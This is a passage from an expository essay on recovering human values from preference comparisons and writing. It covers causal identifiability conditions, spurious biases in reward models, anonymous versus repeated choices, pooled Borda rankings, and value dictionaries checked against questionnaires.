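All of these results depend on the analyst knowing what people are judging. Most work on comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards within each fragment, but Knox and colleagues doubt this. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall and another has just escaped with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first car because it has lost nothing yet, although most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge each action by its regret. When people compared short routes in a delivery game, regret predicted their choices better than summed rewards did. A reader who compares two half-finished letters could likewise be judging the sentences so far or where each letter is heading.

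### Three conditions for learning from recorded choices

Even with the right planner, an analyst wants to know how a person would judge texts that the person never saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of cause and effect, like predicting how a patient would respond to a drug. The pair of texts is the treatment and the choice is the outcome. They list conditions that together are sufficient for recorded choices to reveal reward differences:

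- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
- No confounding: which texts people judge is unrelated to how they would judge them.
- Coverage: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Comparisons can't cover every possible text, since almost any new text is one nobody has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Coverage then requires only that every combination of these features can occur.

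Suppose a judge's reward is *a* times a letter's appeal to duty plus *b* times its religious language, and that every letter in the data contains both to the same degree. Then setting (*a*, *b*) to (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) predicts the same choices. The predictions differ only when letters contain more of one than the other, such as a secular appeal to duty, and the data include no such letters.

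Their example of confounding concerns medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts are 10 per cent of users and prefer the detailed answer 80 per cent of the time, while other users prefer it 30 per cent of the time. If experts make 90 per cent of the comparisons on niche topics, the records show a 75 per cent preference for detail. If random users judged the same answers, the figure would be 35 per cent. The Bradley–Terry difference would change from 1.1 to −0.6, so the estimate from the records has the wrong sign for the average user, and more records from the same website would not correct it.

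Two experiments show what happens as the conditions begin to fail. In the first, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the "choices" from a formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, then trained reward models on the texts and choices alone. They varied how strongly the two features were correlated in training and tested the models on new pairs, including some in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

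| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs in which the features conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A pair of texts shows how a judge trades one feature off against the other only when the features conflict, meaning that each text scores higher on one of them. If the features are normally distributed, half of all pairs conflict when the correlation between the features is 0, but only 14 per cent do when it is 0.9. Having fewer conflicts makes the judge's weights harder to estimate from limited data, though unlimited data would still reveal them. This problem is realistic, because the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

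The second experiment concerned confounding. In one dataset, some people had written requests for help and judged how helpful the responses were, while others had tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmless they were. Other researchers had added artificial judgements that applied the other standard to each set of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the prompt matched the judge's aim. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the prompt and the aim did not match.

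| Share of training pairs in which prompt and aim matched | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60.0% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Model with a separate output for each aim | 62.9% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, also trained to ignore the type of prompt | 63.7% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

With 10 per cent of mismatched pairs, the third design was 3 points better than the ordinary model. With no mismatched pairs, it was slightly worse, because a better design cannot supply information missing from the data. Its accuracy on matched prompts rose from 66.3 to 68.4 per cent as the confounding increased, so a developer who tested the model only on data collected in the usual way would have thought it was improving. The experiment also made the task easier by giving every model the judge's aim, which voters rarely state.

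### Separating values from biases with a label

People's choices also depend on things they do not value. A judge may favour long or flattering answers without caring about length or flattery. Ng and colleagues call such features spurious and ask when an analyst can recover the remaining latent variables as a block.

Their first theorem requires a label for the bias, such as a text's length or whether it contains a flattering phrase. A latent variable counts as free of bias if it is independent of the label. The main condition, a form of sufficient variability, is that any set of latent profiles that the bias-free variables alone cannot describe must have different probabilities under at least two values of the label.

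The proof is by contradiction. The learned block must have the same distribution under every label. If it depended on a spurious variable, some range of the block's values would correspond to a set of profiles whose probability changes with the label, so the block's distribution would change too.

The condition is much stronger than it looks. Suppose honesty varies independently of length. Consider the set of texts that are either short and less honest than the median, or long and more honest than the median. This set contains half of the short texts and half of the long ones, so its probability is 50 per cent regardless of how many texts are long. No label for length can change that probability, so the condition fails.

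The conclusion can then fail as well. Let honesty and kindness be independent standard normal variables, and rotate each text's pair of values by 90 degrees for every unit of length above the average. A text of average length with values (1, 0) keeps them, but a text one unit longer with the same values gets (0, 1). At every length, the rotated values have the same distribution as the originals, so a mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces the same texts under every label. This is the earlier twist of tradition and benevolence, except that the angle depends on length instead of distance from the origin. A reward model that used the rotated values could reward two equally honest and kind texts differently because one was longer. Pairs of texts that differed only in length would rule out the rotated model, since the values would have to stay the same within each pair.

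The definition of bias may also cover qualities that a judge values. If careful writers tend to write longer texts, care is not independent of length, so the method discards it along with the padding.

### Separating values from biases with several judges

The second theorem uses several judges instead of a label. Each judge's reward is a weighted sum of some of the latent variables, plus noise, and the theorem recovers the variables that all the judges use. In an illustration by Ng and colleagues, one judge uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, so the shared block is 3 and 4.

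Sparsity helps by ruling out some rival models. Suppose variable 1 is length, variable 3 is honesty and variable 4 is kindness, and a rival model replaces honesty with honesty + length. The second judge ignores length, so the rival model has to subtract length to match this judge's preferences, and the judge now appears to use four variables instead of three. An analyst who prefers the model with the fewest links would reject it. Replacing honesty and kindness with their sum and difference adds no links, because both judges already use both variables. The analyst therefore recovers honesty and kindness as a block, not as separate values.

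Two judges would not be enough in practice, because the theorem requires as many judges with linearly independent weights as there are latent variables, so at least five here. It also assumes that each judge's rewards are observed, whereas real judges usually supply choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated choices would determine the rewards up to an additive constant and a choice of unit, and neither affects which variables a judge uses.

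Ng and colleagues conclude that the shared variables are the valued ones by also assuming that every judge uses all the valued variables and that no spurious variable influences every judge. If variable 4 were length instead of kindness, and both judges favoured long texts, the method would recover length as part of what people value. Ng and colleagues accept that the data cannot distinguish a bias shared by every judge from a value. The method could also make the reverse error. If variable 2 were respect for tradition, which only the first judge cares about, the method would leave it out as if it were a bias. When judges disagree about values, the method recovers only the values they share, which may be very few.

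The experiments test only the method that uses a bias label. On simulated data with a two-valued label, the recovered and true blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. In the text experiments, the researchers planted biases in the training data and then changed them in the tests. In one dataset, an agreeable phrase tended to appear with correct answers. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

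| Lowest accuracy across the tests | Agreeable phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier method that penalises dependence on the bias | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

The ordinary model did worse than chance on the shoe reviews because it had learned the bias and the tests reversed that bias. The new method avoided most of the drop in accuracy, though 60 per cent is a low score for telling positive reviews from negative ones. The preferred answers were the factually correct ones or the correct labels, so the experiments show that the method can resist a known bias but do not show that it can find anyone's values.

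### Many environments and a factored reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that replaces the bias label with several environments that differ only in their spurious variables. The theorem uses the same variability condition as Ng and colleagues' first theorem, so it has the same weakness. But it also requires the learned block to contain enough information to predict the reward. This excludes the rotation by length, because no one could work out the reward from the rotated values without also knowing the text's length.

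This extra requirement limits the result, because the theorem also assumes that the true block is minimal, meaning that it contains only what the reward depends on. Suppose the reward is honesty plus kindness, with noise that does not depend on the text. A text that scores 2 on honesty and 0 on kindness then has the same distribution of rewards as one that scores 0 on honesty and 2 on kindness, so the minimal block contains only the sum. The theorem would recover how much the judge likes a text but not which value is responsible.

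Their reward model splits a language model's representation of a text into two parts. It predicts the reward from one part, and training pushes the other part to contain nothing that helps predict the reward. The training uses no environment labels, so the results are evidence about the design and not about the theorem.

On dialogue, the new model picked the preferred response 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On datasets unlike the training data, the figures were 62.3 and 59.7 per cent. The gains were larger when the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of the preferred responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. The ordinary model's accuracy then fell by 11.4 points and the new model's by only 1.7.

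The most direct test used mathematics. The researchers replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one and changed nothing else. The new model lowered its reward in 86.1 per cent of cases and the ordinary model in 65.0 per cent. Editing one feature at a time gives good evidence of what a reward depends on. In mathematics, though, everyone knows in advance which feature should matter, whereas there is no agreed standard for how much a judge should care about tradition.

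### Votes and choices that nobody designed

Votes on websites resemble the judgements that AI developers collect, but they meet fewer of the conditions. Readers decide for themselves what to read and when to vote, so people who dislike a topic seldom judge texts about it, the same problem as with the medical experts. Frauen and colleagues describe similar gaps in AI developers' own logs, where judges see some responses more often than others and many responses are never judged. Consistency is also doubtful, because a reader who sees that a comment already has 500 votes may vote differently from one who sees no total, so the pair of texts alone does not determine the choice.

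A vote for one comment also doesn't show which other comments the voter read. Analysts can compare vote totals, but earlier comments have had longer to collect votes. Yang and colleagues included one such dataset, SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. The ordinary reward model matched 54.2 per cent of these preferences and the factored model 53.9 per cent, both close to chance. This may be because both models learned from judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness while Reddit users reward other things, or because the votes are too noisy to predict.

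Websites automatically record some bias labels, such as a comment's length, position and time of posting, but nobody records how flattering it is. Websites also have far more than five judges, but they usually publish only vote totals, and the theorem about several judges requires each judge's rewards. A site could fix much of this by showing each voter two randomly chosen texts, hiding the totals and recording each voter's choices. Random assignment would remove the confounding, and a varied enough stock of texts would improve coverage.

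When people write about their own choices, they sometimes explain them. Someone who writes "I took the job near my mother, although it paid less" names both options and gives a reason, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting reasons along with choices. But people make such a choice once, so we cannot calculate a reward difference from how often they pick each option. We learn only that being near their mother was worth at least the lost pay. An election gives each voter one choice between whole bundles of policies. If every candidate who favours lower taxes also favours stricter policing, we cannot tell from votes alone which of the two a voter wanted.

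Successive drafts may be the best natural comparisons. When a writer changes "cheap houses" to "affordable houses", the two versions have the same author, topic and audience and differ in one word. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that developers construct similar pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. But the writer may have made the change out of respect for the people who live in the houses, or because an editor would have made it anyway.

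## Whose values are recovered when many people write?

A corpus mixes the choices of many people, often with no record of who made which. Suppose a website shows 1,000 residents two letters, one against the road through the wetland and one in favour, and 500 prefer each. The residents may all be wavering, and might choose differently tomorrow. They may form two camps that never change their minds. Or they may have no preference, and have picked a letter only because the site didn't let them answer "neither". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices cannot distinguish these populations, however many choices the site collects.

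### One even split, three populations

In their model, a person who compares two texts prefers the first (+1), prefers the second (−1) or has no preference (0). A forced choice turns each 0 into +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. Let *m* be a person's average response over many occasions. It is 1 for someone who always prefers the first text, and 0 for someone who wavers evenly or never has a preference. Three numbers then describe how a population responds to a pair of texts:

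- μ is the average of *m*, which shows which way the population leans.
- τ is the variance of *m* between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that are really "no preference".

Anonymous choices determine μ, because the share of people who choose the first text is (1 + μ)/2. But they only limit α and τ, with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If 70 per cent choose the first text, μ is 0.4, but up to 60 per cent of the responses could be coin tosses, or τ could be as high as 0.84.

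| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose the letter against the road | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs of different people who disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who contradict themselves when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who choose "neither" when they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice reveals the two camps. Given a person's tendency *m*, their two answers are independent, so the product averages *m*². The covariance of the two answers across the population is therefore the variance of *m*, which is τ. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. But repeated answers cannot separate waverers from people with no preference, because both answer at random. Letting people abstain shows who has no preference, but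 does not separate waverers from firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an analyst needs both kinds of data to determine all three numbers.

Real populations are mixtures. Suppose 30 per cent of residents always oppose the road, 30 per cent always support it, 20 per cent waver and 20 per cent have no preference. If residents must choose on the site, 20 per cent of people contradict themselves and 50 per cent of pairs of different people disagree, so τ is 0.6. If they can abstain, 20 per cent do, so α is 0.2.

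Even these three numbers do not determine what the population is like. They also fit a population split into two equal camps, where each person has no preference a fifth of the time and otherwise sides with their own camp 98 per cent of the time. Forcing each person to choose four times would barely distinguish the two populations, because all four answers would agree for 65 per cent of people in the mixture and 62 per cent in the two camps.

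The distinction affects how to act on the choices. An AI developer might average out choices when people waver, personalise responses when they fall into firm camps, and ask for more information when they have no preference. If two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test based on those choices will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time. Saravanan and colleagues simulated this decision with 512 anonymous choices per question, and a rule that used only these choices did little better than chance. Adding either repeats or abstentions solved part of the problem, and adding both let the rule reliably recover all three correct actions. The researchers generated the data from the constructions in their proofs, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about how people answer.

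People may not answer as the model assumes. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would look like lasting conviction. If undecided people tend to click on whichever letter comes first, even μ is misleading. Lasting disagreement also need not be about values. Two judges who care about the same things could disagree every time if one takes "the better letter" to mean the more persuasive one and the other takes it to mean the more honest one.

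### Repeats and abstentions in a corpus

Several texts by one author can serve as repeated answers, although this extrapolates from experiments with fixed questions. The closest theoretical support is in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, where Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that without information about the judges, most practical methods cannot consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Linking pairs of judgements by the same person makes an approximate estimate possible.

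Suppose 100 residents each post twice about the road, with 100 posts supporting it and 100 opposing it. We can count how many residents changed sides only if we know who wrote each post.

Removing duplicate texts, a common step in preparing a training corpus, can distort the evidence more than losing posts at random. If one resident posts the same objection twice and another changes sides between posts, deduplication removes one of the first resident's posts but keeps both of the second's. The remaining pairs of posts linked to the same person would then make residents seem to change their minds more often than they do.

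Even when a corpus keeps author names and duplicate posts, two posts by one author rarely answer the same question. The author may have copied the later post from the earlier one, or changed their mind in the years between. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing disagreement, note that user histories can help separate lasting preferences from changes over time. We could, for example, check whether posts a year apart contradict each other more often than posts a week apart.

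Abstention is harder to find in a corpus, because people with no view about a road seldom write to say so, and their silence looks the same as that of people who are busy or afraid. Even datasets built to record preferences have often omitted the answer "no preference". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reported that no substantial preference dataset included ties, and that instructions to judges typically ruled them out.

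A corpus with author names may therefore reveal τ but not α. In the mixed population of residents, a μ of 0 and a τ of 0.6 would show only that the share of responses with no preference is between 0 and 40 per cent.

### Opposed groups that cancel out

Besides how much people disagree, an analyst may want to know what types of people there are and how many belong to each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the analyst cannot learn this if each person chooses only once between two texts, even with infinitely many people.

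Suppose a person's reward for a letter is a weight *w* times how traditional the letter is, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If half the population has weight *w* and the other half has −*w*, the two groups' choices cancel out and every pair of letters splits evenly. The split is the same whether *w* is 1, 3, or 0, meaning nobody cares about tradition.

A majority preference can also mask opposed groups. If 60 per cent of a population like tradition and 40 per cent dislike it equally strongly, their combined choices between every pair of letters are the same as if 20 per cent liked it and 80 per cent did not care.

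Offering three letters instead of two breaks the tie. One letter is modern (−1), one is mixed (0) and one is traditional (+1). People who favor tradition and people who oppose it both tend to avoid the mixed letter, so their effects on how often it is chosen add up.

| Population | Split between any two letters | Share who choose the mixed letter out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about tradition | 50–50 | 33% |
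| Half have weight 1, half −1 | 50–50 | 24% |
| Half have weight 3, half −3 | 50–50 | 5% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options from each person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that rewards be linear in known features, that those features vary enough, that the options people see be unrelated to their preferences, and that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails. For text, requiring known features assumes that much of the problem is solved, because the analyst must already have a correct measure of how traditional each letter is. The condition about options fails when readers choose what to read.

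Instead of choosing among three texts, each person can make many comparisons between two. Each person must then make at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as the representation has features, so a representation with 4,096 features requires at least 4,096 comparisons per person. Each comparison would also need repeating, because the calculation uses the person's probability of choosing one text over the other, which cannot be estimated from a single choice.

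In one experiment, simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, each made one choice. When users chose between two phrases, the trained models' accuracy for the opposed types was 51.5 and 55.0 per cent. When users chose among three, it rose to 58.4 per cent for both, though accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained on much more data with the true types reached 76.0 and 77.3 per cent for the opposed types, so most of the gap remained even when users had three phrases to choose from.

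### What a pooled ranking measures

Developers often train a single reward model on everyone's choices without searching for types. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks texts by their Borda count if it fits the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. A text's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

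Suppose residents are considering no road, a narrow road and a motorway. Sixty per cent rank them in that order, and 40 per cent prefer the narrow road, then the motorway, then no road. "No road" beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, so its average share is 60 per cent. The narrow road gets 40 per cent against no road and 100 per cent against the motorway, so its average is 70 per cent. A pooled reward model would therefore put the narrow road first, though it would have put "no road" first if nobody had suggested a motorway.

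A population's apparent values can thus depend on which alternatives are being discussed. Shirali and colleagues stress that unlimited data does not remove this effect. They estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

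The Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Shirali and colleagues imagine that a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have an average reward of 1, compared with 1.33 for the other two. But they win just over half of their comparisons with each, so a pooled model ranks them first. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

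In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. Suppose the information distracts the 80 per cent of users who are well off, lowering their utility by 1 unit each, and raises the utility of the other 20 per cent by 10. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 1.2, but 80 per cent of users vote against it. If the minority gained only 2, mentioning the grants would lower average utility by 0.4, and the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang conclude in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it is unclear whether standard alignment methods satisfy users even on average.

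### Whose preferences are stronger?

Knowing who made each choice does not tell us how strongly people feel compared with one another. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1 for no road and 0 for a road, and Ben's are 0 and 1. Each option has a total of 1, so they tie. If we triple Ben's utilities to 0 and 3, the road wins by 3 to 1. Ben still makes the same choices, even between gambles, so we cannot tell from either person's choices whether his utilities should be 0 and 1 or 0 and 3.

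How consistently Ben chooses the road would not show it either, because a person may choose consistently when the difference in utility is large or when they reliably act on small differences. To compare Ana with Ben, we have to assume that their choices are equally noisy.

Shirali and colleagues rely on this assumption when they show how to learn average rewards if people of every type judge every pair. Their method in effect treats decisive people as caring more. Someone who agonises over the road because both the wetland and the jobs matter to them could count for less than someone who barely cares but always gives the same answer.

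Other ways of combining rewards require still more information. Suppose we choose whichever option is better for the person who gets the least from it. A road gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, and no road gives them 2 each, so we choose no road. Now add 10 to both of Ben's rewards, which changes none of his choices. The road then gives Ana 3 and Ben 11, and no road gives them 2 and 12, so we choose the road. The sum of the rewards is tied both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this sort of reversal, which rules out several popular rules for protecting the worst off. Weighted sums also need weights, which the choices do not supply.

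We could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that nobody counts for more by having larger numbers. This would treat a visitor who would hardly notice the road as caring about it as much as a resident who may lose their home to it. Rescaling is a normative assumption, like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann say we need in order to infer values from behaviour. Shirali and colleagues likewise regard how to combine rewards as a social and policy question.

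### Two fixed points on the scale

Some of the missing information can come from asking people to judge each text on its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a Gaussian reward model, in which the reward of a text follows a normal distribution with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*. The standard deviation represents how much opinions of the text vary. The probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

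Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. As with other utilities, these probabilities do not determine the zero point or the unit, which the means and standard deviations share.

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchor labels remove the ambiguity. Each label records whether a text's reward reaches a fixed threshold, such as "acceptable" or "good". Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the lower and upper thresholds, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the normal scores of the shares of labels that reach them. Then

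*s* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = *t*₁ + *s* × *z*₁.

Suppose the cutoffs on a reward scale are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84 per cent of judges call a frank letter acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, the normal scores are about 1 and 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If 69 per cent call a sarcastic letter acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, the scores are about 0.5 and 0, so the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The letters have the same average reward, but judges' opinions of the sarcastic one are twice as spread out.

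This works only if everyone means the same thing by "good". If Ben is a harsh marker, the method treats his strictness as a low opinion of the letter. The standard deviation also mixes lasting disagreement between people with each person's wavering, and only repeated judgements could separate the two. Star ratings in online reviews would be natural anchors in a corpus, but generous and strict reviewers use the stars differently.

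A simulation confirmed that two anchors recover both the mean and the standard deviation. The method also improved reward models on four real datasets, but the anchor labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges. The improvement is therefore evidence that the extra labels help, but not that people share a scale.

### Which alternatives count as different?

Every method so far takes the list of alternatives as given, but a reward model first converts each text into a representation and must give the same reward to any two texts with the same representation. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this affects which disagreements an analyst can see.

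Suppose a third of readers rank three letters A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular even though no individual reader's are. No single reward can match these proportions, just as none can match one person's circular preferences.

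Dong and colleagues use an example with the same proportions. If the representation records only whether a letter opposes the road, and both A and C do, the model cannot distinguish A from C. The combined letters then tie with B, and the circle disappears. A representation that separates all three letters shows the circle again. In this example, the best single reward gives every letter the same score under either representation and fits the choices equally badly. The misfit comes from merging letters that people distinguish in the first case, and from forcing a group's preferences into one ranking in the second.

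Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of a reward model's error always divides into error from merging texts and error from conflicting preferences. As the representation becomes richer, the first falls, while a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments on preferences over jokes and sushi, the two parts moved in opposite directions, and the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A reward model could ignore the extra detail in a richer representation, so the best possible fit cannot get worse as long as that representation keeps everything in the coarser one. The rise in total error beyond the intermediate size therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards, not harm from the detail itself.

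The way we represent texts can determine whether a group's values are recoverable, before anyone looks at the data. Suppose some letters oppose a road because of wildlife and others because of house prices. If the representation places them all at the same point because they oppose the road, no number of votes will show which argument people prefer. A representation that separates the two arguments avoids this problem, but the group may still have no consistent ranking to recover, even though every member has one.

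### Groups that exist only in a model

An analyst can respond to such conflicts by fitting several reward functions, each representing a type of person. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each judge's type and improving the model for each type. The analyst chooses the number of types, and the researchers acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum. If regard for tradition varies smoothly across a population, a model with two types will divide people into traditionalists and modernisers, and a model with five types will divide them into five groups. Both may predict choices well even though the population has no such boundaries.

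Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts comparisons well may not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. It might instead pick out people who read the instructions differently or who like long answers. They suggest checking whether the component reappears in new samples of the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple descriptions of people or a few of their earlier answers.

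A model can correctly predict what share of a population will choose an option and still be wrong about the groups within it. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups are equally large, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that half the population will choose A.

How a model divides people into types can also change whose values count. If a model gives three types equal weight, each has a third of the influence. Splitting one type into two nearly identical ones raises that viewpoint's share to half, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting types by the number of people in them would avoid this only if the types are a real division of the population. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend that researchers who attach a value label to a component check the label with people.

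## Do values measured in text match other measures of the same people?

To check value labels based on people's writing, researchers need a separate measure of those people's values, usually a questionnaire. Several teams have collected both writing and questionnaire answers from the same people, and the two sets of scores match only slightly on who holds which values. They match better on the separate question of how the values relate to one another.

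### Counting value words

Chen and Ye asked 230 Chinese speakers to write two short passages, one about the principles that guide their lives and one about activities they wanted to pursue. Participants had a minute to think and five minutes to write at least 150 characters. A program then used a dictionary to count the words related to each value, and divided each count by the total number of words. The dictionary had 8,906 entries after the researchers added synonyms. Participants also filled in a 21-item questionnaire, rating how similar they were to the person described in each item, such as someone who wants justice for everybody.

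The text and questionnaire scores correlated at 0.17 for openness to change, 0.19 for self-transcendence, 0.15 for self-enhancement and −0.01 for conservation. Even the highest correlation, 0.19, is weak. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, it means someone with an above-average text score has about a 56 per cent chance of scoring above average on the questionnaire.

The text score for conservation correlated better with self-reported self-transcendence (0.22) than with self-reported conservation. Chen and Ye suggest a cultural reason. The Chinese phrase for filial piety, for example, expresses both care for others and respect for family tradition, and a dictionary translated from English may miss much of what conservation means in China. Whatever the reason, this is an example of the problem of naming a coordinate, because the researchers called the score "conservation" and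 the questionnaire results don't support that name.

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) introduced the English dictionary used in this work. Experts sorted candidate words into Schwartz's ten values, and the team kept only those that also tended to occur with other words for the same value in at least two of four collections of text. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) applied the dictionary to stories by students in New Zealand. Correlations for single values in the English studies ranged from about −0.07 to 0.33. The table gives averages over the ten values.

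| Study | Writers | What they wrote | Average correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | 767 | Essays on their values and their past week | 0.16 |
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | 1,339 | Facebook updates, at least 200 words each | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 106 | A positive experience and a great challenge | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 152 | Seven memories central to their lives | 0.12 |
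| Fischer and colleagues | 150 | Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 0.01 |
| Chen and Ye | 230 | Guiding principles and desired activities | 0.07 |

The highest average came from a task that asked people directly about their values, and the lowest from invented stories about a boxer, a laboratory, a couple by a river and a nightclub. The topic also affects which values seem important. Achievement was among the top three values in all three sets of student texts but in none of the questionnaires. Fischer and colleagues point out that a story about overcoming a challenge naturally contains words about success.

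The two dictionaries also handle negative statements differently. Chen and Ye count the negation words in each sentence and, if the number is odd, subtract the sentence's value words instead of adding them. "I don't think integrity is important" therefore lowers the writer's score for conformity. Ponizovskiy and colleagues ignore whether a statement is positive or negative. They count both "safe" and "dangerous" towards security, because they expect people who care about security to talk about both.

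Chen and Ye's rule would subtract a point from security for the sentence "This road is not safe," although the writer is probably worried about safety. The English rule gets this sentence right but would get the one about integrity wrong. Each rule is an assumption about the mixing function, and neither holds for all sentences. Chen and Ye's rule may partly explain why their text scores for security correlated negatively with the questionnaire (−0.11).

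### A map with nobody on it

Text scores seem to do much better at recovering Schwartz's circle. Chen and Ye mapped the values from the correlations between their text scores and compared the map with the theoretical circle, using a congruence coefficient on which 1 means a perfect match. The coefficient was 0.96 for the four broad values and 0.91 for the ten narrower ones, compared with 0.999 and 0.976 for the questionnaires.

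These numbers are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The coefficient compares the distances between values on two maps, and because distances are never negative, it stays high even when the maps disagree. Suppose the four broad values belong at the corners of a square, in the order openness, self-transcendence, conservation, self-enhancement. If a map swaps self-transcendence and conservation, openness ends up next to conservation, its supposed opposite. The coefficient is still 0.96, high enough by convention to treat the two maps as equal. Chen and Ye's mapping method also builds in the relative positions that the theory predicts.

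The correlations themselves are more revealing. On the circle, neighbouring values should correlate more strongly than opposite ones.

| Pair of values | Position on the circle | Correlation in questionnaires | Correlation in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.28 | 0.68 |
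| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Openness and conservation | Opposites | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | Opposites | −0.01 | 0.27 |

The questionnaire results fit the theory exactly, but in the text, both pairs of opposite values correlate more strongly than two of the pairs of neighbouring values. Some people may use more value words of every kind, which would raise all the correlations but would not by itself put them in the wrong order.

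The students' stories matched the circle less closely. The overall coefficients were 0.88, 0.84 and 0.86, but the matches ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 when Fischer and colleagues compared each map's two axes with the theory separately. In the first study, power and achievement appeared near opposite ends of an axis, although they are neighbours on the circle. Fischer and colleagues suggest that stories about particular events may reflect the goals people had in those situations, which need not be related in the same way as lasting values.

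Even a perfect map would not show any individual writer's values. Suppose we shuffled the names on Chen and Ye's 230 questionnaires. The correlations between values would stay the same within the questionnaires and within the texts, so both maps would be unchanged. But each text would be paired with a stranger's answers, and the agreement about individuals would disappear. The results for the picture stories come close to this case. The coefficient for the map was 0.86, while the average correlation for individuals was 0.01.

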